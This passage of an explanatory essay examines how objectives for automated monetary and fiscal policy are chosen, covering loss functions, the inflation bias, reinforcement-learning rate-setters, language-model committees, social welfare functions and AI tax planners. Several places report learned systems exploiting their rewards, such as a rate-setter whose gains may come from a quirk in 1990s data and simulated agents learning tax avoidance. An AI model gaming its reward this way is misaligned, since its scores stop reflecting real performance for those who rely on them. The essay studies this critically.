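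The λ from Woodford's formula changes with the estimated effect of output on inflation, although the formula seems to replace a value judgement with a measurement. His κ means that 1% more output raises annual inflation by about 0.1 points. In the oil example the effect is 0.5 points, and putting that slope into his formula gives a λ of 0.25. A small λ also does not guarantee low inflation after a shock. With a slope of 0.1 and a λ of 0.05, the optimiser would respond to the same oil shock by cutting output by 3.3%, and inflation would still be 1.7 points above target.

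The larger difficulty is that the model leaves out most of the harm that people fear from recessions. In its basic version, one household stands for everybody, or equivalently all households insure each other completely. If output falls by 2% in a recession, everyone works slightly less, which is not very painful and brings some extra leisure. Nobody loses a job, and there are no borrowers and lenders whom inflation could make richer or poorer. A small λ is therefore unsurprising. Richer models can give quite different results. Hinterlang and Tänzer keep the weight on output equal to the weight on inflation partly because Debortoli and co-authors found in 2019 that such a weight improved welfare in a larger model.

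### The inflation bias

Even a loss function that correctly describes society's wishes can lead to bad policy. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed this in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the argument in 1983.

It starts from a government that would like output to be above the level the economy can sustain, for instance because taxes discourage work and keep that level too low. Let y* be 1%, λ be 1 and the inflation target be 2%. Workers and firms agree on wages and prices in advance, based on the inflation they expect, and then

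inflation = expected inflation + 0.5y

If people expect 2%, the policymaker can do better than delivering it. Minimising the loss gives output of 0.8% above the sustainable level and inflation of 2.4%. People notice, and expect more inflation next time. The policymaker again finds it worthwhile to go a little higher than they expect. This stops only when the gain from slightly more output just balances the harm from slightly more inflation, which happens when

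0.5 × (inflation − 2) = λ(y* − y)

By then inflation no longer surprises anyone, so y is zero and inflation must be 2 + 2λy*, or 4%. The loss is 2² + 1² = 5. If the policymaker had been able to promise 2% inflation and keep the promise, output would have been at the same sustainable level, but the loss would have been only 1. The extra two points of inflation are called the inflation bias.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares less about output than society does. A smaller λ reduces the bias but makes the central banker respond too harshly to supply shocks. The table adds shocks to the example, which raise or lower inflation by two points, with equal probability, after people have formed their expectations. The last column shows the result measured by society's own λ of 1.

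| Central banker's λ | Average inflation | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 8.20 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 5.56 |
| 0.25 | 2.5% | 6.25 |
| 0 | 2% | 17.00 |

Society does better with an agent who cares half as much about output as it does. An agent who shares society's goals exactly produces a loss almost 50% higher. An agent who cares only about inflation does by far the worst, because he would cut output by 4% to cancel each upward shock. In this model, it is therefore a mistake to copy society's preferences faithfully into the objective of a machine that sets interest rates, unless the machine has some other way to convince people that it will not surprise them.

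### A machine that keeps its promises

A machine might be able to bind itself, because a program can simply lack the option to deviate from a commitment. If it could commit to average inflation of 2% and still respond to shocks with a λ of 1, society's average loss would be 4.2, lower than any central banker in the table can achieve. Rogoff's compromise exists because people cannot easily bind themselves in this way.

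An even simpler fix is for the programmers to set y* to zero. The machine then has no reason to create surprise inflation, and the loss is again 4.2. The programmers would in effect be leaving society's preference for more output out of the machine's objective. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, wrote in 1998 that human central bankers do much the same by not aiming for output above the sustainable level. If he is right, the bias had largely gone before anyone suggested a machine. Inflation in rich countries did fall a long way in the 1980s and 1990s, when human committees set interest rates.

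But, as with Friedman's formula, the machine's owners can change the objective. A government facing an election could wait until firms and unions had settled wages and then change y* from 0 to 1. If people think this is likely, they will expect inflation above 2% even if y* is 0 today. Bennett McCallum made the same objection in 1995 to legal contracts for central bankers, saying they only moved the problem to whoever enforces them.

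Software does have some advantages here. The owners can publish the objective, so everyone sees any change, and they can delay changes to it. If a new objective took effect only after three years, most wage agreements would have expired by then, so a surprise would gain very little. But correcting a mistake in the objective would also take three years. An escape clause could shorten the delay in an emergency, but a government that wanted a boom before an election would be tempted to use it.

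### Rate-setters trained in simulated economies

Several researchers have built artificial rate-setters with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, in this case the negative of the loss. The training takes place in a simulated economy because an untrained system could damage a real one.

Hinterlang and Tänzer fitted two simulated economies to American data from 1987 to 2007, one made of linear equations and the other of small neural networks, which can capture more complicated relationships. The system had no access to the equations. It received inflation and the output gap as inputs and chose an interest rate of zero or above. Its reward fell as inflation and the output gap moved away from their targets, with equal weight on the two squared deviations.

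In the linear economy, its best rule raised the interest rate by about 2.5 points for each point of inflation, compared with 1.5 under the Taylor rule. The average loss over the whole period was 1.80 under this rule, 6% lower than the 1.91 for the Fed's actual decisions, and 1.96 under the Taylor rule. The researchers compared the policies in a model they had fitted to the same years.

In the neural-network economy, the best rules reduced the loss by over 43%, but this figure is much less trustworthy because, when output is below capacity in this economy, a higher interest rate goes with higher inflation. Hinterlang and Tänzer were surprised by this and suggest that the networks learned it from the 1990s, when the economy recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. The Taylor rule does badly in this economy because its higher rates push inflation up. Some of the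 43% may therefore come from exploiting a coincidence in the 1990s data.

Both economies also keep the same equations whatever the central bank does, which is what Lucas objected to. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge this and argue that the effect should be small because the inflation target does not change. They also tested their linear rules in 11 other economic models and found that inflation and output were generally steadier than under the usual rules. This result is more convincing, but it does not cover the neural-network rules behind the 43%.

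To help training, they also added to the reward a penalty of ten times the squared miss whenever inflation or output was more than two points off target. An inflation miss of 1.9 points lowers the reward by 1.8, while a miss of 2.1 points lowers it by about 46. No central bank's mandate contains a jump like this. The researchers left the penalty out when they calculated the final losses, so they scored the system on a different objective from the one they trained it on.

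Flak, at the University of St. Gallen, built a model economy in which people stop trusting the inflation target after the central bank misses it. The reward gives inflation a weight of 1, the output gap 4 and rate changes 2. Flak chose these weights so that each term would account for about a third of the Taylor rule's total loss. The artificial policymaker's loss was 11% lower than the Taylor rule's, even though only the Taylor rule was given the interest rate that keeps the economy in balance. The advantage fell to about 6% when the Taylor rule had better coefficients, and it disappeared in a version of the economy with linear expectations.

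Nearly all of the 11% came from steadier interest rates. Flak reports that without the penalty on rate changes, the machine beat the Taylor rule by only about 0.5%, and it kept inflation slightly further from target. Taylor did not design his rule to keep rates steady, so how impressive the result is depends on whether you agree with Flak's choice of μ.

When the interest rate has been at zero and output is 2% below capacity, the high weight on output leads the machine to wait until inflation reaches about 6% before it starts to raise the rate. This is roughly what the reward favours, though an official might take it for a malfunction. In early experiments the machine also learned to keep inflation above target. This gave it a safety margin against a spiral of falling prices, which it could not stop once the interest rate was at zero. The motive was therefore different from the one in the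 Barro–Gordon story, where the policymaker tries to surprise people with inflation. Flak considered this unrealistic and changed the simulated economy to make such spirals less likely. But the safety margin may be a real argument for higher inflation, since some economists have recommended a higher target for the same reason.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, a Stanford course project from December 2025, Wang, Feinstein and Chen compared nine learning methods with the Taylor rule. They fitted a linear model of the economy to American data from 1955 to 2025 and let the system raise, lower or hold the interest rate each quarter. The objective's weights were 1 on inflation, 0.5 on unemployment and 0.1 on rate changes.

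Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, scored best. It keeps a table of how well each possible move has worked in each situation. It scored −615, against −683 for the Taylor rule (closer to zero is better). Scores varied by several hundred points from one simulated history to the next, so the lead is modest. Of the six learning methods whose scores appear in the main results, four did worse than the Taylor rule, and two did no better than never changing the interest rate. Wang and colleagues point out that they trained and tested every method in the same fitted economy, so the scores do not show how well any method would handle a change in the way the economy works. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the finding preliminary.

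The project aims for 4.5% unemployment throughout, although the US Congressional Budget Office estimates that the sustainable rate was around 6% in the late 1970s. In such an economy, the reward favors more output than the economy can sustain. This corresponds to a y* above zero, which produces an inflation bias. The simulation would not show that bias because nobody in it forms expectations about the central bank. The project also applies the Fed's 2% inflation target to the consumer price index, which makes the target slightly stricter than the Fed's own.

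All three papers present their reward as a version of what central banks want, and two of them cite the Fed's dual mandate. The table applies their weights to the oil shock above. It leaves out rate changes and converts unemployment into output with the same rule of thumb.

| Weights from | λ | Output gap | Inflation above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.125 | −2.7% | 0.7 points |
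| Hinterlang and Tänzer | 1 | −0.8% | 1.6 points |
| Flak | 4 | −0.2% | 1.9 points |

The comparison is rough, because the papers measure inflation differently and Flak's weights partly correct for that. Still, the first machine would sacrifice more than ten times as much output as the last. Differences between algorithms are small by comparison. None of the researchers claims to have found the right weights, and Wang and colleagues call theirs "somewhat arbitrary". Each additional goal would need its own weight. Rawat describes a 2025 study by Khundadze and Semmler in which a system steers public debt as well as inflation and output in a model of the euro area, so someone has to decide how much a point of debt matters.

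### Committees of language models

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the loss function by having language models play the Fed's rate-setting committee. One agent reads market prices, another drafts three policy options, and three "members" discuss them and vote. In tests on the 16 scheduled meetings of 2023 and 2024, the best version correctly predicted the Fed's decision in 15.

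This is a good forecasting record, though perhaps less impressive than it sounds. Predicting "no change" every time would have been right for nine of the 16 meetings. The agents also see the rate forecasts that Fed officials publish and the odds that financial markets put on each outcome, and shortly before a meeting those odds alone usually predict the decision. The underlying model's training data may also have included accounts of some of these meetings. Hou and colleagues argue that the agents' reliance on current information reduces this risk.

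A deeper problem with using the system to set rates is that it scores well when it does what the Fed did, whether or not the Fed was right. In December 2021 American consumer prices were 7% higher than a year earlier and the Fed's rate was still close to zero. A system that copied the Fed perfectly would have kept the rate there and received the highest score. The system has an implicit λ, because it copies decisions that reflect one, but nobody can look it up or change it.

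Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025), in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, come closer to stating an objective. They give each of seven agents a written attitude, ranging from "strong hawkish", which puts controlling inflation first and favours aggressive rate rises, to "strong dovish". Two agents lean hawkish, two lean dovish and three are neutral. The agents see each other's votes and may change their own, and if they cannot agree, the option with the most votes wins. Takano and colleagues test how well the agents reproduce 60 past decisions, and report that debate makes the predictions more accurate. But the attitudes are weights on inflation and employment expressed in words, and the researchers decided how many agents would hold each one. Replacing two of the neutral agents with hawks could change the interest rate, just as changing λ could.

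Neither committee could simply take over from the Fed. FedSight AI relies on officials' forecasts and on market bets about what officials will do. If it set the rate itself, there would be no officials' forecasts to use, and the markets would be betting on what FedSight AI would do.

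## Social welfare functions for taxes and spending

National averages can be enough to define an interest-rate objective but not a budget objective, because much of what taxes and spending do is move money between people. An automated budget system therefore needs a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for a whole society based on how well each person fares.

### What behaviour leaves open

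Under the Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Few people dispute this, but nearly every budget measure makes somebody worse off, so policymakers can rarely use the principle to choose between measures.

Data on how people behave can show what each person prefers, but they do not put different people's utilities on a common scale. If Anna turns down an extra shift for €100 and accepts it for €150, economists can infer roughly what a free evening is worth to her. They describe such choices with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to the options she prefers. If they multiplied all of Anna's numbers by ten, the function would predict the same choices, but a sum of her utility and her neighbour's would now favour Anna in almost every conflict. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) point out in *Utilitarian Social Choice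 and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that nobody can therefore identify average utility from data without some assumption about how one person's utility compares with another's.

Economists often avoid the problem by adding up how much money each person could pay after a reform and still be no worse off than before. They approve the reform if the total is positive. This treats a euro as equally valuable to everyone, which tends to favour the rich, who can pay more for what they want. The total works for comparing one reform with the status quo, but it is a poor objective for an optimiser because it can rank reform A above B, B above C, and C above A. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey defend using the median payment alongside the average, partly because the median requires no comparison of how strongly different people feel. But a reform that gives 51 people €1 each and takes €1,000 from each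 of the other 49 would pass if judged by the median alone.

### From the plain sum to the worst off

Suppose a ministry can bring about one of two distributions of yearly consumption among three people, in thousands of euros: X = (10, 90, 100) or Y = (30, 40, 100). Utilitarians add up everybody's utility:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

Utilitarians argue from impartiality that a gain in well-being of a given size is equally good whoever receives it, so the best policy is the one with the largest total. If utility is proportional to consumption, X is better, with a total of 200 compared with 170.

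Few utilitarians think it is proportional, since an extra €1,000 does more for someone on €10,000 than for someone on €90,000. The usual way to allow for this is a formula associated with Anthony Atkinson, who used it in 1970 to measure inequality:

W = the sum of c^(1−η) / (1−η) over all people

Here c is a person's consumption and η is inequality aversion, which sets how fast the value of an extra unit of consumption falls as a person grows richer. When η is 1, the logarithm of c replaces the fraction. The welfare weight on an extra euro is c^(−η), so a euro for the poorest person in X counts nine times as much as a euro for the person consuming 90 when η is 1, and 81 times as much when η is 2.

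| Formula | X | Y | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (η = 0) | 200 | 170 | X |
| Sum of logarithms (η = 1) | 11.4 | 11.7 | Y |
| Worst-off person only | 10 | 30 | Y |

The ranking changes at an η of about 0.75. Atkinson also expressed the score more intuitively. With η at 1, X is as good as a society in which all three people have 44.8, even though the average in X is 66.7. A planner with this η would give up about a third of all consumption in X if the rest could be shared equally.

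Prioritarians can arrive at the same numbers for a different reason. They hold that a benefit matters more, morally, the worse off the person who receives it, even if it does no more for him than it would for somebody else. They therefore transform utility itself before adding it up:

W = f(u₁) + f(u₂) + … + f(uₙ)

where f rises more and more slowly. A utilitarian who thinks that utility is the logarithm of consumption would give a machine the same instructions as a prioritarian who thinks that utility is proportional to consumption and uses a logarithm for f. They would disagree about what could change those instructions. Evidence that rich people enjoy extra money as much as poor people do would persuade the utilitarian to set η to zero, while the prioritarian would leave f alone.

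The last row of the table is maximin, the rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls:

W = the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they did not know their talents or their place in society. He argued that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities and much to lose, so they would make the worst position as good as possible. He also thought that nobody deserves their natural talents, and that the talented should gain from them only on terms that help the worst off. Rawls meant this for a society's basic institutions, and he measured people's positions by income, wealth and other all-purpose goods instead of utility. A ministry that applied maximin to every budget line would be using it much more widely than he intended. It would have to reject a reform that multiplied the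 consumption of the other two people in Y by ten if it cost the poorest person €1 a year.

Planners can also choose an objective between the average and maximin. In *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), the planner starts with a set of acceptable welfare weights and scores each outcome using the weights in the set that give it the lowest score. If the set contains only equal weights, this gives the average, and if it contains all possible weights, it gives maximin. The set may change with how well off the society is. One version becomes more utilitarian when welfare is low, as in triage, where doctors with too few beds try to save as many patients as they can. Another becomes more Rawlsian when welfare is low, and the mathematics works equally well for both.

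### The optimal tax problem

None of these formulas gives a tax rate on its own. If people earned the same amount whatever the tax, a utilitarian who thought each extra unit of consumption was worth less than the last would take all income and share it equally. Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, trace this result to Francis Edgeworth in 1897 and point out that it is sensitive to how utility changes with consumption. If utility were proportional to consumption, the same planner would redistribute nothing, but if the value of extra consumption declined even slightly, the planner would equalize incomes completely.

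People respond to taxes, and in 1971 the economist James Mirrlees built this into the problem. In his model, the government can see what people earn but not how able they are, so it cannot tell an able person who works little from a less able one who works hard. It chooses a tax schedule T(z), where z is earnings, to maximise the sum of utilities or of transformed utilities. The taxes must cover the government's spending, and each person chooses the earnings they prefer under the schedule. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used the framework that grew out of this work as a benchmark for an AI tax planner, and described it as still dominant in the field.

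In 2001 Emmanuel Saez, a French-American economist, showed that the best marginal tax rate at earnings z depends on three quantities:

T′(z) = (1 − G) / (1 − G + α × e)

G is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than z, scaled so that the population average is 1. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage change in reported income when the share of each extra euro that people keep rises by 1%. The parameter α describes the shape of the income distribution and is higher when many people earn about z and few earn more.

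A small reform shows where the formula comes from. Suppose 100,000 people earn over €100,000, the marginal rate there is 50%, α is 2, e is 0.25 and G is 0.4. The government raises the rate by one point on earnings between €100,000 and €101,000. Everyone above that band pays €10 more, which brings in €1 million. Their loss counts as €0.4 million, so the gain is €0.6 million. But an α of 2 means that about 2,000 people have earnings inside the band. They now keep 49 cents of each extra euro instead of 50, which is 2% less. With an e of 0.25, they therefore earn 0.5% less, or about €500 each. The government loses €250 in tax on each of them, or €0.5 million in total. Their own loss is negligible, because the work they give up was barely worth doing. The reform is worth making, and so are further increases until the rate reaches about 55%, where the gain and the loss are equal.

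Economists can estimate α from tax records and e from how reported incomes changed after past reforms. In a 2012 review, Saez, Joel Slemrod and Seth Giertz put the best estimates of e for the United States between 0.12 and 0.40. But somebody has to choose G. The table shows the best marginal rate for an α of 2.

| G | e = 0.12 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 67% | 56% |
| 0.4 | 71% | 55% | 43% |
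| 0.8 | 45% | 29% | 20% |

A ministry could use better research on e to find the right column, but it could not choose the row, which is the value of G, by studying taxpayers' behaviour. Setting G to 0 gives the rate that raises the most money from high earners, and it means deciding that their losses do not matter at all.

Facts and values are not perfectly separate even here. Legislators can lower e by closing loopholes, so it is partly a result of policy. A utilitarian's G depends on how much people consume after tax, and therefore on the tax rate it is supposed to determine. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), an AI planner divides each worker's utility by his income, a weight its designers chose. The paper notes that e and α also shift when taxes change. The formula describes the best tax system once a government has reached it, so a government that starts somewhere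 else may have to recalculate several times.

### Harsanyi's case for the sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up utilities. It concerns lotteries, meaning policies with uncertain results, and it rests on three premises:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the utility of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up.
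- Society also ranks lotteries by expected utility, using some social utility W.
- If everybody prefers one lottery to another, so does society, and if everybody is indifferent, so is society.

Harsanyi proved that W must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Because of the Pareto premise, W can depend only on people's utilities. If the government tosses a coin between two policies, each person's expected utility lies halfway between their utilities under the two, and W must likewise lie halfway between its values under the two. Only a weighted sum (plus, perhaps, a constant) always meets this condition. Maximin fails it when, for example, one policy gives two people utilities of 0 and 10 and the other gives them 10 and 0. Each policy scores 0, but the coin toss scores 5 because it gives both people an expected utility of 5. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey explain that Arrow's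 impossibility theorem does not block Harsanyi's result, because he restricts preferences to expected utility and drops one of Arrow's conditions.

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society should not always rank lotteries by expected utility. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two identical patients. If it is equally good to treat either one, then on Harsanyi's premises tossing a coin is no better than simply picking one of them. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. A defender of Harsanyi can say that being treated fairly is part of a patient's utility, but one could rescue almost any theory this way.

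Prioritarians reject the Pareto premise when there is risk. Suppose one policy gives two people a utility of 5 each, and another gives 10.2 to one of them, chosen by coin toss, and nothing to the other. Each has an expected utility of 5.1 under the gamble, so both prefer it. A prioritarian who uses the square root for f scores the safe policy at 4.5 and the gamble at 3.2. He would choose the safe policy against both people's preferences, because the gamble is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

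The Pareto premise is also less attractive when people disagree about probabilities. Residents of two regions might all support building a single large hospital in whichever region grows faster, because each group expects its own region to grow faster. At least one group is too optimistic, so their agreement is a weak reason to build the hospital.

Another objection, which Amartya Sen pressed in the 1970s, is that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose under risk, so their sum may not measure total well-being. If Anna is more cautious than Boris, her utility function curves more sharply, but this does not mean that money improves her life less once she is rich.

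Finally, the theorem does not determine the weights. A sum that counts Boris a hundred times as much as Anna satisfies every premise. To justify equal weights, Harsanyi relied on an argument he had published in 1953, that a person with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose the policy with the highest average utility. Rawls's later veil of ignorance is similar but does not use probabilities. In Harsanyi's version, someone who cares only about expected consumption would choose X, and someone with logarithmic utility would choose Y. But to weigh the chance of being Anna against the chance of being Boris, the person choosing has to measure how good both lives are in the same units.

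### Comparing one person with another

Every formula in this section except the median requires comparing different people's welfare. Maximin requires identifying who is worst off, and the utilitarian sum requires judging whether one person's gain is larger than another's loss.

Even perfect comparisons could lead to unwelcome results. Suppose Anna and Boris both have logarithmic utility, but Boris gets twice as much out of any level of consumption. If they have €90,000 between them, the sum of their utilities is highest when Boris gets €60,000 and Anna gets €30,000. If Anna enjoys money less because of a disability, she also ends up with less money, which Sen considered a decisive objection. Saez and Stantcheva report that respondents to their online survey were reluctant to redistribute according to people's tastes. The two researchers think the public accepts extra help for objective needs,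 such as high medical costs.

Most applied work uses the same utility function for everyone. This convention is reasonable and prevents the results above, but no one has shown that people are equally good at turning money into well-being.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to compare people's utilities without outside moral judgements. They call utilities comparable if all of them can be measured in the same unit, for instance a good that always adds one to everybody's utility with each extra unit. But more than one unit may qualify. Suppose Anna would always trade an hour of free time for €10 and Boris would always trade one for €50, and a reform gives Anna €40 and costs Boris €50. The total falls by 10 when measured in euros but rises by three when measured in hours, because Anna gains four hours and Boris loses one.

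Caradonna and Raines accept that different units generally lead to different utilitarian rankings, and that choosing between them requires further economic or moral reasons. They do not claim to measure what people feel. Their result makes Harsanyi's reliance on his kind of utility look less arbitrary, because it is one of the few kinds that pass their test for choices under risk.

### Weights for desert and opportunity

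So far a person's weight has depended only on how well off he ends up. Many people also care how he got there, for example whether he worked for his income or was lucky. Saez and Stantcheva therefore set the weights directly instead of deriving them from an overall objective. The weights can depend on earnings, taxes paid, family background or anything else society considers relevant. A small reform that leaves the budget balanced is an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses. Saez's formula still applies, with the new weights averaged into G.

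In a libertarian version, a person's weight rises with the tax he already pays. If each euro of tax raises his weight as much as k euros of lost consumption would, and incomes are fixed, the best tax rate is 1/(1 + k). The rate is 100% for a utilitarian, whose k is zero, and 50% when k is 1. Any k above zero avoids the complete equality that Edgeworth's argument led to. The survey respondents' views fell between the utilitarian and libertarian extremes.

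Other weights address more specific objections. A government could give no weight to people who would work if benefits were lower. This reduces the optimal level of benefits, but it also supports raising them in a recession, when fewer people can find jobs. Weights can also rule out a tax on height. Tall people earn more on average, so a utilitarian planner should in principle tax them more, and Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Weinzierl argued in 2010 that this counts against utilitarianism. With the weights that Saez and Stantcheva propose, a government may tax one group more than another only if this helps the group that pays more.

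Sher (2021), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, found a serious problem with this approach. His example uses libertarian weights and three equally large regions, the East, the Interior and the West. With his numbers scaled up to euros, everyone would earn €40,000 without taxes, and the effort of earning it would be as bad for them as losing €20,000. Under policy A, people in the East pay a fixed tax of €20,000 each, while people in the Interior face a tax rate of 100% and so neither work nor pay tax. Policy B swaps the taxes of these two regions. People in the West pay €10,000 each under both policies. The two policies raise the same revenue, and each person is equally well off under either one, because someone who works and pays the €20,000 tax ends up no better off than someone who doesn't work.

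Since nobody minds which policy applies, A and B count as equally good. Suppose the government takes a small sum from each easterner and gives it to a westerner. This makes things worse under A, where easterners already pay more tax than westerners, and better under B, where they pay less. But people are still indifferent between A and B once the transfer is in place, so the two policies with the transfer also count as equally good. The ranking is therefore circular: B with the transfer is better than B, which is as good as A, which is better than A with the transfer, which is as good as B with the transfer.

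Sher proved that such circles exist whenever a person's weight can change while their utility stays the same. Weights that avoid these circles come from a sum of transformed utilities, and the transformation may differ from person to person. A system can therefore consistently favour people from poor backgrounds, because backgrounds are fixed, but not people who have paid more tax. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) gives an explicit formula that groups people by background and has a parameter θ for aversion to unequal opportunity. When θ is zero, the formula is average utility. As θ rises, groups with worse prospects count for more.

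Saez and Stantcheva had acknowledged that their method can evaluate only small reforms and cannot rank two tax systems that no small reform would improve. Officials who consider one reform at a time may be able to accept this limitation. An optimiser that kept making any change its weights favoured could repeat Sher's cycle indefinitely, recording two improvements each time.

This reflects an older conflict, since no ranking can be consistent, fully respect the Pareto principle and reflect values beyond people's own preferences. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 2001 for leaving out those values, Sen was willing to give up the Pareto principle, and Saez and Stantcheva in effect gave up consistency. Sher leans towards Sen's position and suggests that a large gain in fairness could be worth making everyone slightly worse off.

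### Rights as constraints

Many people would exclude some matters from the welfare sum. Suppose a tax office could save €50 million a year by freezing suspects' bank accounts without a hearing, but this would wrongly cost 1,000 innocent families €5,000 each. The total gain would exceed the total loss even if each euro the families lose counted five times. The designers could add a penalty for every wrongly frozen account, but that would put a price on the right to a hearing. With a penalty of €40,000 per family and ordinary weights, freezing the accounts would still produce a net gain of €5 million.

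The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights are "side constraints" on what anyone may do to other people. He distinguished this from the goal of minimising violations, which could justify violating one person's rights to protect several others. Rawls also put basic liberties ahead of maximin and would not have traded them for higher incomes, even for the poorest. Sher insists that any ranking of outcomes be consistent, but he allows that what a government ought to do may not depend on maximising anything.

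Due process works well as a constraint because it concerns procedure. An office can always give its reasons and hear a family before it freezes their account. But no office that handles millions of cases can guarantee that an innocent family never loses money, so a constraint requiring that guarantee would rule out every policy.

Utilitarians can accept such constraints too. Harsanyi thought that people should judge general rules by their consequences. A guaranteed hearing may well do more good than deciding case by case, since people can plan their lives without fearing the tax office. On this view, a programmer should still enter the right to a hearing as a constraint, but legislators could drop it if it stopped doing good.

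People disagree more deeply about which rights belong on the list. Nozick argued that taxing earnings is on a par with forced labour, and a system that treated his view as a constraint could not redistribute earnings, whatever its social welfare function. Rights also cost money to uphold. Prompt hearings require judges, and somebody has to decide how many to pay for and how long a family may wait for a hearing.

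## AI tax planners in simulated economies

Saez's formula gives the best tax rates only after someone has estimated how strongly people respond to taxes. It also assumes that one person's response doesn't change other people's incomes. In a simulated economy, a planner (the agent that sets policy for the others) can instead try a tax, see how the simulated workers react, and try another. Several research groups have built such AI planners since 2020. They still had to choose a score for judging tax systems, and some of these scores have odd consequences.

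### How the AI Economist works

Researchers at the software company Salesforce and at Harvard built the best-known planner, the AI Economist, and published a revised version in 2021. In that version, Zheng and colleagues put four or ten agents on a map where stone and wood appear at random. An agent can move around, gather materials, trade them for coins, or use one unit of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill, which never changes. Every action takes effort, and building a house takes ten times as much as gathering a unit of wood. Each agent tries to maximise

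utility = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the agent's coins and L is its total effort so far. With η at 0.23, each extra coin is worth slightly less than the last.

A run lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner picks a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, from 0 to 100% in five-point increments. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares it equally among the agents. The planner can see the agents' coins and trades but not their skill, much like the government in Mirrlees's model.

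The planner and the agents are neural networks that learn by reinforcement learning. Training them together is difficult because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. An untrained agent that faces hard work and high taxes may also learn to do nothing. The agents therefore practised without taxes first, and the penalty for effort rose gradually. They then faced nearly random taxes, with a cap that rose from 10% to 100%, so that they learned to respond to many different tax systems. The planner then began to search for good rates while the agents continued to adapt.

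The agents specialized without being assigned jobs. Those with low building skill learned to gather and sell wood and stone, and the most skilled agent bought materials and built houses.

The researchers trained planners on two objectives. One multiplies the agents' total coins by an index of equality. The other, which they call utilitarian, averages the agents' utilities, weighting each in inverse proportion to the agent's income. The name is a little misleading because the 2020 version of the paper used "utilitarian" for a sum of utilities with equal weights.

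### Gains over Saez's formula

The researchers first tested the method in an economy where theory already gives the optimal tax rates. A hundred agents each chose their working hours once and did not trade. The planner arrived at nearly the same tax rates as Saez's formula and the same level of welfare, which is good evidence that the training works.

In the economy with building and trade, the planner did better than the formula. The table shows its gains on the main map.

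| Number of agents | Gain on the utilitarian objective | Gain on equality times productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

The percentages in the two columns are not comparable. Equality times productivity is measured in coins, so a 12% gain has a definite meaning. Utility has no natural zero, so adding 100 to every agent's utility would make the 8% smaller without changing anybody's behaviour.

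The comparison in the right-hand column also favors the planner. In both comparisons, the researchers gave Saez's formula welfare weights that fall in proportion to income, which roughly suits the utilitarian objective, whereas they trained the planner directly on equality times productivity. Zheng and colleagues reported a 16% gain on that objective in the 2020 version, where they also acknowledge that their Saez taxes do not explicitly aim at it. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving the formula a different objective from the planner's.

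In another respect, the comparison gave Saez's formula an advantage. The formula needs the elasticity of taxable income, e. Zheng and colleagues estimated e at about 0.87 by training agents under a range of flat taxes and comparing their total incomes. But the formula's taxes scored best with e set to about 3, so they used that value instead. With G at 0.4 and α at 2, as in the earlier example, this change lowers the best tax rate from 26% to 9%. A finance ministry could not choose e this way, because it would have to try out many tax systems on the whole country.

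*The AI Economist* attributes much of the gap between 0.87 and 3 to trade. When the tax rate on high incomes rises, the most skilled agent builds less and buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the poorest agents earn less even though their own tax rate has not changed. Saez's formula omits this effect. Real economies have such links too, so the finding is a fair criticism of the formula, but a game with four players cannot show how large the effect is in a country.

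The agents also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins a year and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 60. High earners in the simulation learned to alternate between high and low incomes whenever the rates fell at higher incomes. They did not do this under a version of the US federal income tax, whose rates only rise with income. The AI planner's gains already account for this avoidance.

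In simulations with four agents, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets just below and just above. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for an intuitive explanation of such schedules, so a minister could defend one in parliament only by citing its high score.

Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legislative Models*, replaced everything the planner could observe with a fixed list of ones. The planner could no longer react to the economy but performed just as well, so a fixed set of tax rates was apparently enough. The researchers also tested a simple method that repeats whichever policy has worked best so far and occasionally tries a random one. It matched or beat the AI Economist in two of the three other simulated settings they used.

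For anyone writing an objective, the most important result is that the choice of objective can change which of two ordinary tax systems, neither using an AI planner, scores higher in the simulation. Saez's taxes always scored higher than the US federal tax on the utilitarian objective, but the US tax often scored higher on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

### What equality times productivity rewards

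The product sounds like an even-handed compromise between two goals, but it can be rewritten as a weighted sum of incomes, and the weights are surprising. The 2020 paper defines equality as

equality = 1 − Gini × N / (N − 1)

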